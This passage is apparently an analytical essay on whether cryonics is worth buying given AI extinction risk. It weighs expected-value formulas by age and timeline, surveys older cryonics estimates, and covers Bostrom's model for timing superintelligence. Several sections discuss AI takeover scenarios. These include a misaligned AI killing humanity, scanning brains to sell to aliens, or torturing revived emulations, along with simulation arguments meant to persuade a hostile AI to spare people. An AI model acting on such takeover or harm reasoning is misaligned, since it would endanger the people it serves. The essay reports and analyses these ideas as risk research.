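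Harms also gives a personal reason for arranging preservation. Part of Harms never quite believed that AI would transform the world, and kept pushing for retirement plans and burdensome diets. Making the arrangements eased the worry behind this and made a loved one's illness a little less frightening. Members get this comfort while they are alive, so it is one of the few benefits of cryonics that don't depend on humanity surviving. It doesn't count for people who don't feel calmer after signing up.

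### Would a misaligned AI keep the brains?

All these calculations assume that a preserved person is lost if AI destroys humanity. Harms mentions two reasons why that might be wrong, without putting much hope in either. A rich AI civilisation might keep preserved people as records, much as a wealthy person would keep a great-grandmother's notes instead of burning them for fuel. It might also keep them to sell, in case it met aliens who wanted to meet humans.

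Greenblatt estimates that keeping all living humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources a misaligned AI could eventually reach, and that keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. A few hundred preserved brains would take far less. The difficulty is finding a reason for the AI to use any resources on them.

One proposed reason is curiosity. In an older LessWrong discussion, one participant claimed that many superintelligences would study their own origins intensely, because humans would be an important clue to what aliens might be like. Others objected that one generation of humans would probably supply more than enough data, and that the AI could learn as much from other AIs, or from raising or simulating new people. Each additional brain would also teach it less than the one before. Another participant thought an AI could wipe out living people at little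 risk to itself if it recorded their genomes and brain wiring for later use, though this would preserve the information without bringing anyone back to life.

Trade has a longer history as a reason for AI to spare people. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) traces a related idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Nelson promised that if humans ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A hostile AI could then never be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare humanity. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) collected around 40 similar arguments and addressed them to a future AI. One is that an AI can change its mind after sparing humanity but not after killing everyone. Turchin also includes a section headed "Kill us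 in reversible way".

Soares rejected the simulation argument, partly because he expects that a superintelligence could tell when it is in the real world. He also doubts that humans could bargain with it, since they couldn't check whether it would keep a deal. But in the discussion of his post, he called it plausible that an AI would scan human brains before destroying them and store the scans in case aliens wanted to buy them. Elsewhere he has doubted that this is more likely than not. It would require aliens who exist, care about humans, can pay, and don't alter the people they buy. He also expects most versions to involve what people would ordinarily call death.

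One participant in the same discussion gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered that estimate to about 20%. This participant explicitly did not count it as killing if the AI preserved everyone's brains and later revived them. Cryonics members have little reason to disagree, since they already accept that someone can be legally dead and still come back.

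The AI might also spare people because it cares about them slightly. A critic of Greenblatt replied that slight caring wouldn't be enough, because a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy. The critic compared the AI to someone who likes peaches much more than apples and so spends the whole budget on peaches. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring they mean a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of the available resources, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critic doubted that AI systems would resemble humans in this. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so the dispute is about what kinds of goals training tends to produce, and there is little evidence either way.

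Even if one of these motives exists, it may not help preserved people much. An AI that wanted human minds could scan billions of living brains, which would be in much better condition. Preserved people would mainly add variety, such as first-hand memories of the 1930s, and a buyer might need only a few of them. An AI that cared slightly about humans might not think of frozen bodies as humans. Preserved people also couldn't refuse revival, and whoever revived them might treat them badly.

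Suppose, generously, that there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI would keep preserved people and that somebody would later revive them into a good life. At a 50% risk of extinction, this chance would raise the remaining share of the benefit from 50% to 55%. At a 95% risk, it would raise the share from 5% to 14.5%, nearly tripling it. The possibility therefore matters most to people who are almost certain that AI will kill everyone. Even so, at a 95% risk, niplav's 30-year-old with LEV in 2040 would have a benefit of about $4,800, well below the $11,800 cost.

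## Could a preserved person be revived into a life worse than death?

If AI kills everyone, a preserved person ends up no worse off than if they had been cremated, apart from the money and time they spent on cryonics. But a hostile revival could be worse for them than staying dead. If it were bad enough, even a very small chance of it could outweigh the benefits of cryonics, even if cryonics were free.

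niplav thinks this is quite unlikely, because most bad futures don't lead to revival at all. After a collapse, or under a permanent dictatorship, nobody would have the technology or the resources to spare, and anyone who wanted victims could create new people more easily than repair old ones. This is less reassuring about a dictator who controls a superintelligence and so has the technology.

niplav also quotes two reasons that Christiano gave in 2013 for expecting a good future. The people making decisions will want good lives for themselves, and some of them will be altruists. Both reasons assume that people make the decisions, so they offer no comfort if misaligned AI takes over, which Christiano now considers a high risk.

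### What would a hostile reviver want with an old brain?

niplav describes four ways a preserved person might wake up to a terrible life. In each, the reviver needs a reason to prefer a preserved brain to a living one.

One possibility is a cruel superintelligence with no rivals. A malicious person might have built it that way, or its designers might have tried to give it good values and narrowly failed. It would scan preserved people and run copies of them in severe pain. If it simply wanted suffering, it would have little reason to revive them, because they would add almost nothing to the billions of living people and the new minds it could create. To single them out, it would have to care who suffered. A tyrant with a grudge might, but few cryonics members have enemies like that. A narrow failure is more worrying for ordinary members, because the designers might well have wanted the AI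 to revive the dead. If it learned to bring back everyone in storage but misunderstood what makes life worth living, it would revive them even though living brains were easier to use.

Someone might also revive preserved people to get information from them. niplav imagines agents that don't care about humans and can't read a preserved brain directly, so they revive its owner and interrogate them for a very long time. An old brain may hold the only first-hand memories of some events. But a reviver who understood the brain well enough to repair it could probably read those memories without waking anyone. The danger is greater if emulation works by copying structure that nobody understands, because questioning the copy might then be the easiest way to learn what it knows.

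The strangest scenario is an "ascended economy", in which trade continues after it has stopped serving human wishes and most or all people have died. An algorithm holds a member's money, with instructions to pay for revival at some point and little or no guidance about what to do next. The revived person might soon die again because the economy has no use for them. Or the algorithm might keep them alive and maddeningly bored for hundreds or thousands of years, just to fulfil the contract. It could not use a living person's brain instead, because the contract is for a particular person. This scenario is unlikely because the system would have to honour a dead customer's contract after letting nearly everyone else die.

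The last scenario is forced labour, a relatively common reason for not signing up. Someone could scan the brain, run it as an emulation and put it to work, perhaps as thousands of copies. niplav argues that if emulation is widespread, employers will prefer copies of the most capable people, and cites Hanson's estimate that most emulations would come from fewer than about a thousand originals. Competition would also make free emulations as cheap as enslaved ones. If emulation stays rare, the few groups capable of it are unlikely to come across one of the roughly 500 people in storage, although the same circles discuss emulation and cryonics. AGI weakens the motive further, because if a superintelligence makes revival possible, AI can already do the work and there would be little reason to use a repaired brain from 2026.

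niplav does see a legitimate worry if the law forbids scanning living or recently dead people but not preserved ones. The law already treats the two groups very differently. Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* describe members after legal death as human remains, which they must donate to Alcor as an anatomical gift. Stealing them would presumably count as body snatching, but a failing provider might abandon or sell them.

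### Are preserved people in more danger than the living?

In the 2025 LessWrong discussion about cryonics and extinction risk, an Alcor member doubted that a misaligned AI would be more likely to use preserved people than living ones, because reconstructing a damaged brain would probably not be easier than scanning an intact one. The member conceded that preserved people would still be exposed to whatever an AI did to human minds after a takeover.

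The person who started the discussion argued that if an AI announced some time in advance that it would upload people, living people could still end their lives first, while preserved people could neither refuse nor escape. This difference would matter to anyone who preferred death to a high probability of endless suffering.

The Alcor member agreed that preserved people have much less ability to respond, but didn't find this decisive, because an AI that wanted to upload someone wouldn't give them a chance to prevent it. Announcing its plan would be a needless mistake, unless most people wanted to be uploaded and the AI was using the offer to bargain. Someone might see a takeover coming earlier, but they would be acting on a guess, and if they were wrong, they would lose their life when the future was going to go well.

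The reply is convincing about living people, but it doesn't settle whether to sign up for cryonics. People who aren't preserved are buried or cremated, and no AI can hurt someone whose brain no longer exists. So for people who die before an AI takeover, the danger comes entirely from being preserved. People still alive at the takeover are in danger whether or not they have a cryonics contract.

How much preservation adds to a person's risk of exposure to a hostile AI therefore depends heavily on age. The 30-year-old in niplav's model who expects LEV in 2040 has about a 1% chance of dying first, so nearly all of their exposure before then comes from being alive. Most 80-year-olds will die within 15 years, so preservation could account for most of their exposure.

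### Instructions for the future

Members can try to protect themselves by leaving instructions. Under a 2012 Alcor contract that niplav quotes, Alcor would attempt revival when it judged in good faith that revival was in the member's best interests. Members could attach a written, audio or video statement of their preferences, which Alcor would follow where possible. niplav suggests using this statement to refuse emulation, revival after more than a certain number of years, or continued storage in an ascended economy.

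Only a reviver who respected the member's wishes would obey a refusal of emulation, so the refusal would block friendly revivals by emulation without preventing hostile ones. It would also rule out the method that practitioners surveyed in 2025 thought most likely to work. The only protection against a reviver who ignores instructions is for someone to destroy the brain first.

A later contract gives members less to rely on. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement* promises best efforts at revival once Alcor judges that the member can be "satisfactorily revived and rehabilitated" and that this is economically practical. It doesn't mention a statement of preferences. Members record their choices in the *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum*, which covers matters such as whether to preserve the head or the whole body, what to do with badly damaged remains, and whom to contact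 if storage is in danger. The form has no place for conditions on revival or a request to destroy the brain.

Even the choices on the form are not fully binding. Alcor promises good-faith efforts to follow them but keeps "sole and absolute discretion", and says it owes members no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put their interests first). If it can't continue to look after people, it may hand them to another organisation with different policies, whose good faith it doesn't guarantee. Alcor may also end a preservation whatever preferences the member stated. It could use that power to keep people away from a hostile AI, but the terms don't require it to. The detailed procedures instead cover what happens if money runs out. Alcor must then look for another organisation, and give the member's contacts 90 days' notice before it ends the preservation.

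Nectome offers clients more control. According to Harms, it plans to interview them before the procedure about what they would want as the world changes. They can say whether they want to be among the first people revived or wait until the method is well established, and whether they would accept uploading if biological revival weren't possible yet. They can also name countries their remains should never enter, and ask for cremation if war, tyranny or AI seems to threaten a fate worse than death. Harms got the impression that Nectome would take these wishes very seriously.

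Nectome may not carry them out, though, because it plans to transfer legal control of its clients to a separate nonprofit. Harms expects that if Nectome collapsed, some clients might end up with their families or another cryonics organisation. Any clients who ended up in Arctic permafrost instead might have nobody there to cremate them.

Whoever has custody would also have to recognise the danger and act in time. The Alcor member in the 2025 discussion didn't think cryonics companies were competent enough to trust with an instruction to destroy a brain. The member would rely on a company to do this only after getting to know an employee, judging them highly competent and trustworthy, and hearing them promise to take personal responsibility. That employee might have left decades before the instruction was needed.

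The decision would be hard even for a very good employee. A takeover may have no obvious start, and an AI that wanted the brains could stop anyone who waited for certainty. But someone who acted on an early warning might cremate people who would otherwise have woken up to a good life.

### How bad would it have to be?

Suppose a preserved person has a 3% chance of a good revival if humans keep control of AI, which is roughly niplav's estimate after allowing for poor preservation. If misaligned AI takes over, suppose they have no chance of a good revival and a 0.03% chance of a hostile one. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that last number, so this one is only an illustration. Ignoring the price, cryonics has no expected benefit when

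chance of good revival × value of good revival = chance of hostile revival × harm of hostile revival.

| Risk of takeover | Chance of good revival | Chance of hostile revival | Harm needed to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.003% | 900 times the value of a good revival |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.015% | 100 times |
| 95% | 0.15% | 0.0285% | about 5 times |

People who are almost certain of a takeover therefore have much more reason to worry about hostile revival, because by their estimate a good revival is very unlikely and a hostile one is slightly more likely. The invented 0.03% matters just as much. If it were 0.3%, all the thresholds would be ten times lower. At a 95% risk of takeover, a hostile revival would then meet the threshold if it were only about half as bad as a good one is good.

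How bad a hostile revival would be depends on how long the suffering lasts, how intense it is and how many copies of the person suffer. Suppose a year of suffering is as bad as a good year is good. Then one person suffering for 426,000 years would be 100 times as bad as niplav's 4,260 good years are good. A hundred copies suffering for 4,260 years each would be equally bad, if harm to every copy counts in full. Some people think no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering, so for them any chance of it is enough reason to refuse cryonics.

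Anyone can make the expected value of cryonics negative by imagining a long enough torture. niplav leaves out astronomically good futures to avoid Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. People who accept that rule should also leave out astronomically bad futures, because counting only the bad extremes would bias the result against cryonics.

niplav did allow for bad futures in the simulation for a 20-year-old, by letting years after revival have a negative value. The text calls good and bad futures equally likely, but the results don't fit that description. The worst 5% of outcomes were losses of more than about $2 million, while the best 5% were gains of more than $58 million. If good and bad years had balanced out, the average would have been a loss equal to the cost, not a gain of $18 million. The simulation therefore doesn't show that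 cryonics is worth buying if a revived person is as likely to suffer as to flourish.

niplav adds that someone who follows a precautionary principle might not want to sign up until they could rule out futures with negative value. Nobody will ever be able to rule them out completely, and the same principle would be a reason not to have children, who might also live to see a takeover.

An instruction to cremate can help, but only if it works fairly well. Suppose the risk of takeover is 50%, and the instruction prevents half of the hostile revivals but false alarms also prevent a tenth of the good ones. The instruction is then worth having if a hostile revival is more than 20 times as bad as a good one is good, and cryonics stops being worthwhile at 180 times instead of 100. If the instruction prevents only 5% of hostile revivals, with the same rate of false alarms, it is worth having only above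 200 times, and anyone who thinks a hostile revival would be that bad should refuse preservation.

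## How do these effects combine for people of different ages and beliefs?

For people who don't reject cryonics out of fear of a hostile revival, the decision depends on eight quantities.

- N is the chance of dying before longevity escape velocity (LEV), from causes other than AI.
- q is the chance that the provider preserves them well, if they die.
- x is the chance that AI kills everyone before anyone can revive them.
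- s is the chance that storage lasts until then, if humanity survives.
- r is the chance that somebody can revive them and does, if everything else has gone right.
- V is the value of being revived, in today's dollars.
- P is the price of preservation, which falls due only at death.
- F is everything a member pays whether or not they die, such as dues and the time it takes to sign up.

The expected benefit is N × q × (1 − x) × s × r × V. If an insurer charges a fair premium, the expected cost is N × P + F. Dividing both by N gives the condition for cryonics to be worth buying:

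q × (1 − x) × s × r × V > P + F/N.

The left side is the value of one preservation, and the right side is its cost. F/N spreads the fixed costs over the people who end up using the service. If 100 members pay $3,000 each in dues and one of them dies, the group has paid $300,000 for one preservation.

N no longer appears on the left side, because an earlier LEV reduces the cost of insurance and the chance of needing cryonics by the same proportion. The date of LEV still affects F/N, because dues don't fall in proportion to the risk of death, and s, because a shorter wait is safer. If a provider charged nothing until death and signing up took no time, F would be zero and a member's age would make no difference.

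As an example, take q = 0.7, s = 0.95, r = 0.1, V = $5 million, P = $100,000 and F = $3,000. V is Hanson's figure before he halved it, which values each year at $100,000 forever, discounted at 2% ($100,000 ÷ 0.02).

With no extinction risk, one preservation is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $332,500. If N is 1%, a preservation costs $100,000 + $300,000, or $400,000, so cryonics isn't worth buying even with no extinction risk. If N is 40%, a preservation costs $107,500, and cryonics is worth buying as long as the extinction risk is below about 68%.

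### Three ages and three dates

The table below uses the same q, r, V and P, with N from the life table. Dues are $600 a year until LEV. Storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, counted from today, and revival becomes possible when LEV arrives.

| Age | LEV arrives in | N | Worth of one preservation with no extinction risk | Cost of one preservation | Highest extinction risk at which it pays |
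|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 years | 0.8% | $332,500 | $475,000 | Never pays |
| 30 | 15 years | 3% | $301,000 | $400,000 | Never pays |
| 30 | 30 years | 11% | $259,000 | $263,600 | Never pays |
| 60 | 5 years | 5% | $332,500 | $160,000 | 52% |
| 60 | 15 years | 22% | $301,000 | $140,900 | 53% |
| 60 | 30 years | 71% | $259,000 | $125,400 | 52% |
| 80 | 5 years | 26% | $332,500 | $111,500 | 66% |
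| 80 | 15 years | 83% | $301,000 | $110,800 | 63% |
| 80 | 30 years | nearly 100% | $259,000 | $118,000 | 54% |

The 30-year-old gets more value from cryonics if LEV comes later, because more of the dues go towards a preservation that actually happens. For the 60-year-old, the date makes almost no difference, because a longer wait lowers the dues per death but makes storage riskier, and the two effects roughly cancel out. How dangerous AGI will be matters more to the 60-year-old's decision than whether it comes in 2030 or 2045.

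The 80-year-old does best with an early LEV, because someone who will probably die soon gains more from the shorter storage. The table's limit is slightly too low for an 80-year-old who expects LEV in 30 years, because it includes 30 years of dues and most people that age live only about nine more years. With nine years of dues, the limit rises from 54% to about 59%.

Age matters here mainly because it helps predict N. A 30-year-old with a 90% chance of dying from an illness within five years would have a limit of about 69%, higher than the limit for anyone in the table. But the table assumes people can buy insurance at a fair price. Someone who makes a nonrefundable prepayment pays P whether or not they die, so their cost per preservation is (P + F)/N. For an 80-year-old who expects LEV in five years, that cost is about $396,000, and cryonics is no longer worth buying at any extinction risk.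 If LEV is 15 years away, prepaying is still worthwhile up to an extinction risk of about 56%.

### Which inputs change the answer

Halving any factor on the left side has the same effect as halving any other, so the most important factors are those whose estimates could be furthest from the truth. V is the most uncertain, with Hanson's $2.5 million and niplav's $213 million differing by a factor of 85.

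With niplav's value, even the 30-year-old who expects LEV in five years should sign up unless the extinction risk is above about 97%. With Hanson's value, the 60-year-old should sign up only if the risk is below 3% to 6%, depending on the date, and the 80-year-old only if it is below 9% to 33%. Two people who agree about AI and cryonics can therefore reach opposite conclusions about signing up because one values a very long life much more.

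*How much should we value life?* offers a way to test a high value of V. It argues that a 10% chance of living 100,000 years gives a life expectancy of at least 10,000 years. Cryonics then looks well worth the money, but the risk of dying in a car crash costs about $25,000 a year, up from about $250 if a life is worth $10 million. The author accepts that driving probably isn't worth it at that price. People who justify cryonics with thousands of future years but still drive for convenience may not believe their own figure.

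The quality of preservation can also change the answer. If q is 0.15, Harms's estimate for adequate perfusion in a typical patient, a preservation with LEV 15 years away is worth $64,500. That is less than P alone, so cryonics isn't worth its cost at any age.

This also shows when a better but more expensive procedure is worth buying. With LEV in 15 years and no extinction risk, each 10 percentage points of q are worth $43,000. Harms gives Nectome's list price as $250,000, which is $150,000 more than the P used here. If the cheaper provider achieves 70%, even perfect preservation wouldn't justify the difference. If it achieves 15% and Nectome achieves 70%, the improvement is worth about $236,000, more than the extra $150,000.

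Until the end of April 2026, Nectome offered its procedure for as little as $20,000, paid in advance. For a 30-year-old with a 3% chance of dying before LEV, this works out to about $667,000 per preservation. But buyers can transfer the purchase, and the chance that at least one of two 60-year-old parents dies within 15 years is about 39%. If the 30-year-old values a parent's revival as highly as their own, the cost falls to about $51,000 per preservation, and the purchase is worthwhile at extinction risks of up to 83%. These figures leave out the considerable risk that Nectome closes before anyone in the family needs the procedure.

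Fixed costs mostly affect the young. Suppose a provider charges no dues, but signing up takes 40 hours that a 30-year-old values at $50 each. If LEV is five years away, that $2,000 of time works out to $250,000 per preservation. Adding P brings the total to $350,000, slightly more than the $332,500 the preservation is worth.

### The factors depend on one another

Multiplying these probabilities is correct only if each is estimated given the others. N and r are the hardest to keep consistent, because an AI that makes revival possible will probably also produce cures that keep people from needing revival.

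Suppose a 30-year-old thinks two futures are equally likely. In one, AI succeeds quickly, LEV arrives in five years, and a preserved person has a 20% chance of revival. In the other, progress stalls, LEV takes 30 years, and the chance of revival is 2%. The average N is 5.9% and the average r is 11%, which seems to give a 0.65% chance of both needing revival and getting it. But the right calculation works out each future separately:

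0.5 × 0.8% × 20% + 0.5 × 11% × 2% = 0.19%.

Multiplying the averages makes cryonics look more than three times as useful as it is, because it combines the high death rate of the slow future with the good technology of the fast one. For an 80-year-old, the same mistake gives 6.9% instead of 3.6%. This error is smaller because many 80-year-olds will die before the cures arrive even in the fast future, and fast progress helps those people most.

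Extinction and storage failure also overlap. A commenter on *I will not sign up for cryonics* gave a 70% chance that preservation keeps enough of the mind and that storage then lasts, and put the overall chance of survival at about 35%. The commenter warned against counting the same catastrophe as both extinction and the loss of the tanks. A war that kills everyone should count toward x but not lower s, because s applies only to futures where humanity survives.

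The same commenter pointed out that a 20-year delay before superintelligence would make humanity's survival more likely but expose the tanks to 20 more years of ordinary accidents. At a 1% annual failure rate, the delay reduces a preserved person's chance of lasting in storage by about 18%. If the extinction risk is 50% without the delay, the delay helps them only if it brings the risk below about 39%.

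### Planning for a range of dates

Nobody knows when LEV will arrive, and using a single best guess can give the wrong answer. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous 2023 post by an American born in 2001, shows how large the error can be. It simulates many possible futures using a range of AGI dates with a median of 2034. In the futures where AGI eventually cured aging, the cure took five years on average.

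The author had a 43% chance of living to see aging cured, a 35% chance of dying from AGI, and a 22% chance of an ordinary death. That 22% consists of a 10% chance of dying before AGI, 1% of dying between AGI and the cure, and 11% of surviving AGI but dying because nobody ever solved aging. Few people die between the ages of 22 and 38, so someone who assumed AGI in 2034 and a cure in 2039 would have put the chance of an ordinary death at 2% or 3%. Most of the need for cryonics therefore comes from futures where those dates are wrong.

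The AGI dates are now three years old, and a commenter called the five-year gap "an extremely wild claim", but the lesson doesn't depend on the exact figures. It also doesn't justify the author using 22% as N with an optimistic r, because half of that 22% comes from futures where AGI arrives but never solves aging, and revival would probably be unlikely in those futures too.

The solution is to calculate the total gain or loss for each date and then average them, weighted by probability. Suppose a 30-year-old thinks there is a 60% chance that LEV will arrive in five years, with a 50% extinction risk, and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 30 years, with a 20% extinction risk. They value revival at $10 million, and the other inputs match the table.

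Signing up has an expected loss of about $1,100 if LEV arrives in five years and an expected gain of about $16,600 if it takes 30. Someone who planned for the median date would not sign up, but the probability-weighted average of the two cases is a gain of almost $6,000.

Even so, this person would do better to wait if they could count on signing up later at the same price. Nearly all the gain comes after the first five years, and by then they will know whether LEV has arrived. Membership during those five years costs about $900 more than it is worth.

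But if 5% of people who intend to sign up lose interest each year, as niplav assumed, 23% would do so within five years. Waiting would then lose about $1,500 in expected future benefit, so joining now is better.

Harms, in *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, also considers several futures, in which AI creates a utopia, kills everyone, slows down, or leads to some messy mixture. Harms concludes that preservation is a reasonable purchase across this range, but concedes that some young people might be fine without it if AI goes well soon. Harms doesn't give the futures probabilities or compare the benefit in each with the price, so readers can't tell from the essay for whom preservation costs too much.

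### Earlier estimates

People were multiplying probabilities to estimate whether cryonics would work long before they worried about AGI timelines. Harris (1989), in *Will Cryonics Work?*, used a 13-factor equation proposed by the chemical engineer Dale Warren. It resembles the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many alien civilisations they might detect. Harris, a physician, calculated a 15% chance of success using optimistic values for the factors and 0.23% using pessimistic ones.

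AI isn't among the 13 factors, but nanotechnology plays a similar part. Harris thought that patients could be revived only with molecular machines, and that the same machines might destroy the world. He gave humanity and the patients a 20% to 50% chance of surviving them, which makes him about as pessimistic as many people who now fear AI. He considered separately whether nanotechnology was possible, whether anyone would develop it, and whether revival would be cheap and legal, but a superintelligence could affect all of these at once.

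Harris's equation also has no N, because he was estimating his chances if he were frozen the next day. This affects his estimate of how much effort cryonics deserves. He assumed 1,000 years of life after revival, compared with a normal lifespan of 75, and calculated that even a 0.23% chance of success justified spending 3% of his time on cryonics, or about half an hour a day. For a 30-year-old with a 3% chance of dying before LEV, the same reasoning justifies only about a minute a day.

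Mike Perry, a computer scientist, replied in an appendix that seven of Harris's factors were one social problem. If cryonics became popular, it would be more likely to stay legal, its providers would be more likely to survive, and people would be more willing to pay for revival. Perry expected vitrification to start this process, and gave a 60% to 90% chance that researchers would perfect it within 20 years. Treating the social factors together raised his overall estimate to between 13% and 77%.

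Perry was right that the factors aren't independent, but he was too optimistic about later developments. Providers now vitrify brains, but not reversibly, and cryonics is still rare. Perry also estimated a 1% to 50% chance of a good social outcome if vitrification did not arrive in time. Using that range for a patient still in storage lowers the overall estimate to between 0.3% and 45%.

Other estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Merkle's *Will Cryonics Work?* gives at least 85%, but only assuming good preservation, no dystopia, and the successful development of nanotechnology, so its figure is close to an estimate of r alone. *How long will Alcor be around?* cites a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers in which the average estimate was 22.8%, assuming no major global catastrophe, so anyone who uses that figure still has to account for extinction risk. The post itself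 estimates that the true chance is at least a hundred times lower.

Jeff Kaufman's 2011 calculator gives a 0.2% chance of revival with its suggested values, according to a list that niplav quotes. At that probability, revival would have to be worth at least $50 million to cover the cost of a $100,000 procedure. The estimate combines doubts about preservation, which a later AGI can't improve, with doubts about the long wait and the missing technology, which it could. The total alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

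Harris thought that memories of the 20th century would be valuable once machines had made almost everything else cheap. Marginal Revolution's *The economics and probabilities of cryogenics* (2005) argues that even he was too optimistic, because nobody will care enough to thaw anyone out. AGI could make revival cheap, but that wouldn't settle whether anyone will want to do it.

### The limits of multiplying guesses

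More's *What is the probability of cryonics working?* objects that almost none of Harris's 13 probabilities are objective. Providers might eventually have enough cases to estimate how often they reach a patient in time, but most of the other probabilities concern events that will happen once or never. Many also depend on members' choices, such as where they live and whether they keep their paperwork up to date.

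More's other objection is that the answer depends on how many steps someone divides the problem into. Thirteen factors at 90% each multiply to 25%, and at 70% each they multiply to about 1%. Anyone can make success look unlikely by adding steps and giving each one a probability that sounds generous. The condition in this section has only five factors on its left side, which partly explains why it looks more favorable to cryonics than Harris's equation does.

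Some evidence suggests that dividing the problem up helps, because people tend to overestimate the chance that a long series of events will all happen. But Hanson, who had broken cryonics into ten steps, wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, about research in which people who estimated a whole event directly did better than people who estimated its parts. He replied that the research hadn't tested conditional probabilities, where each step assumes the earlier ones have succeeded.

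People also have poor intuition for the results. One commenter put more pessimistic numbers into Hanson's ten steps and said the chance was around one in a billion, which seemed "about right". The numbers multiply to about one in seven million. Forecasts of the final result are also unstable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that someone who died and was frozen today would wake up was around 30% at one point in 2021, and 5.8% when More checked it later. niplav recorded 2%.

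The right side of the condition is much more reliable than the left because it comes from life tables and price lists, so it is safer to calculate that side first and then ask whether one preservation could be worth that much. With LEV in 15 years, the 60-year-old in the table has to believe that a preservation is worth at least $140,900, and the 30-year-old at least $400,000.

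## Would wider brain preservation weaken the case for rushing to AGI?

The hope that AI will cure aging is an argument for building AGI as fast as possible, as well as a factor in individual decisions about cryonics. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could have saved them, each year of delay means roughly that many preventable deaths. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder".

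Counting lives can also favour delay. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay saves more people than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Brain preservation could strengthen the case for waiting, since a death during the delay would be less of a loss if the person might later be revived.

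### How long is it worth waiting for a safer AI?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway but gives no weight to creating additional people. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the loss of all future generations doesn't make it worse.

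In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it lowers everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence stops aging. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

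The simple model compares launching now with never launching, but people could also launch later, when safety research has made AI less dangerous. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to launch. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live another

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) ÷ m₁ years.

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400), and P(t) is the chance that a launch at time t kills everyone. The first term covers the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years people can then expect to live.

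The best time to launch is when the risk P(t) has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. The best wait is then 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If research removes only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately even at a 50% risk, because people die much faster than the risk falls.

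That last result depends heavily on how people value their future. If they count each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, the best wait goes back to zero. Bostrom warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The model also overestimates how many people die during a short delay. Its 2.5% yearly risk of dying implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. It also spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough to survive a ten-year delay. With the actual death rate of about 0.75%, people starting from a 20% risk should wait roughly ten years instead of 8 months, even after accounting for the rise in that rate as they age.

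Averages also hide a conflict between age groups. An 80-year-old has about a 6% chance of dying each year at first, so by the same rule they should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 36%. A 30-year-old's yearly chance of dying is about 0.16%, and at that rate they should wait for a risk below 1%. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want AGI early, and that the case for speed is stronger if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

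### What if fewer people died in the meantime?

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time until AGI exists from any pause before its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it.

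He then asks what would happen if medicine made death rare before deployment. The table below shows the best length of pause once AGI exists, in a scenario where AGI is five years away. Safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI exists. The annual rate then rises to 70% for about four months, before falling to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The last two columns assume that the yearly risk of dying falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it.

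| Risk if launched today | Ordinary mortality, 3% discount rate | Very low mortality, 3% discount rate | Very low mortality, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 13.6 years | 29.4 years |

At a 3% discount rate, nearly eliminating death adds between a few months and nine years to the pause. The effect is limited partly because safety improves fastest early on, and partly because people who discount the future are impatient even when they aren't dying. Mortality and discounting together reduce the value of future benefits by 5.5% a year, and removing almost all the mortality still leaves a reduction of 3.1%. At a 1.5% discount rate, the yearly reduction falls from 4% to 1.6%, so it can make sense for people facing a high risk to wait for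 decades. However, Bostrom gives no figures for ordinary mortality at 1.5%, so some of the difference in the last column may come from the discount rate alone.

The improvement can affect the decision before it arrives. In another of his examples, people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch AGI in 50 years, because the wait would do them no more harm than a delay of less than 10 years would now.

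### Preservation instead of a cure

Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss cryonics. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who helped run the surveys of neuroscientists and physicians, applied the same reasoning to cryonics in an August 2026 essay, *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*. The Cryonics Society calls the essay speculative commentary and an unusually original attempt to connect cryonics with AI safety.

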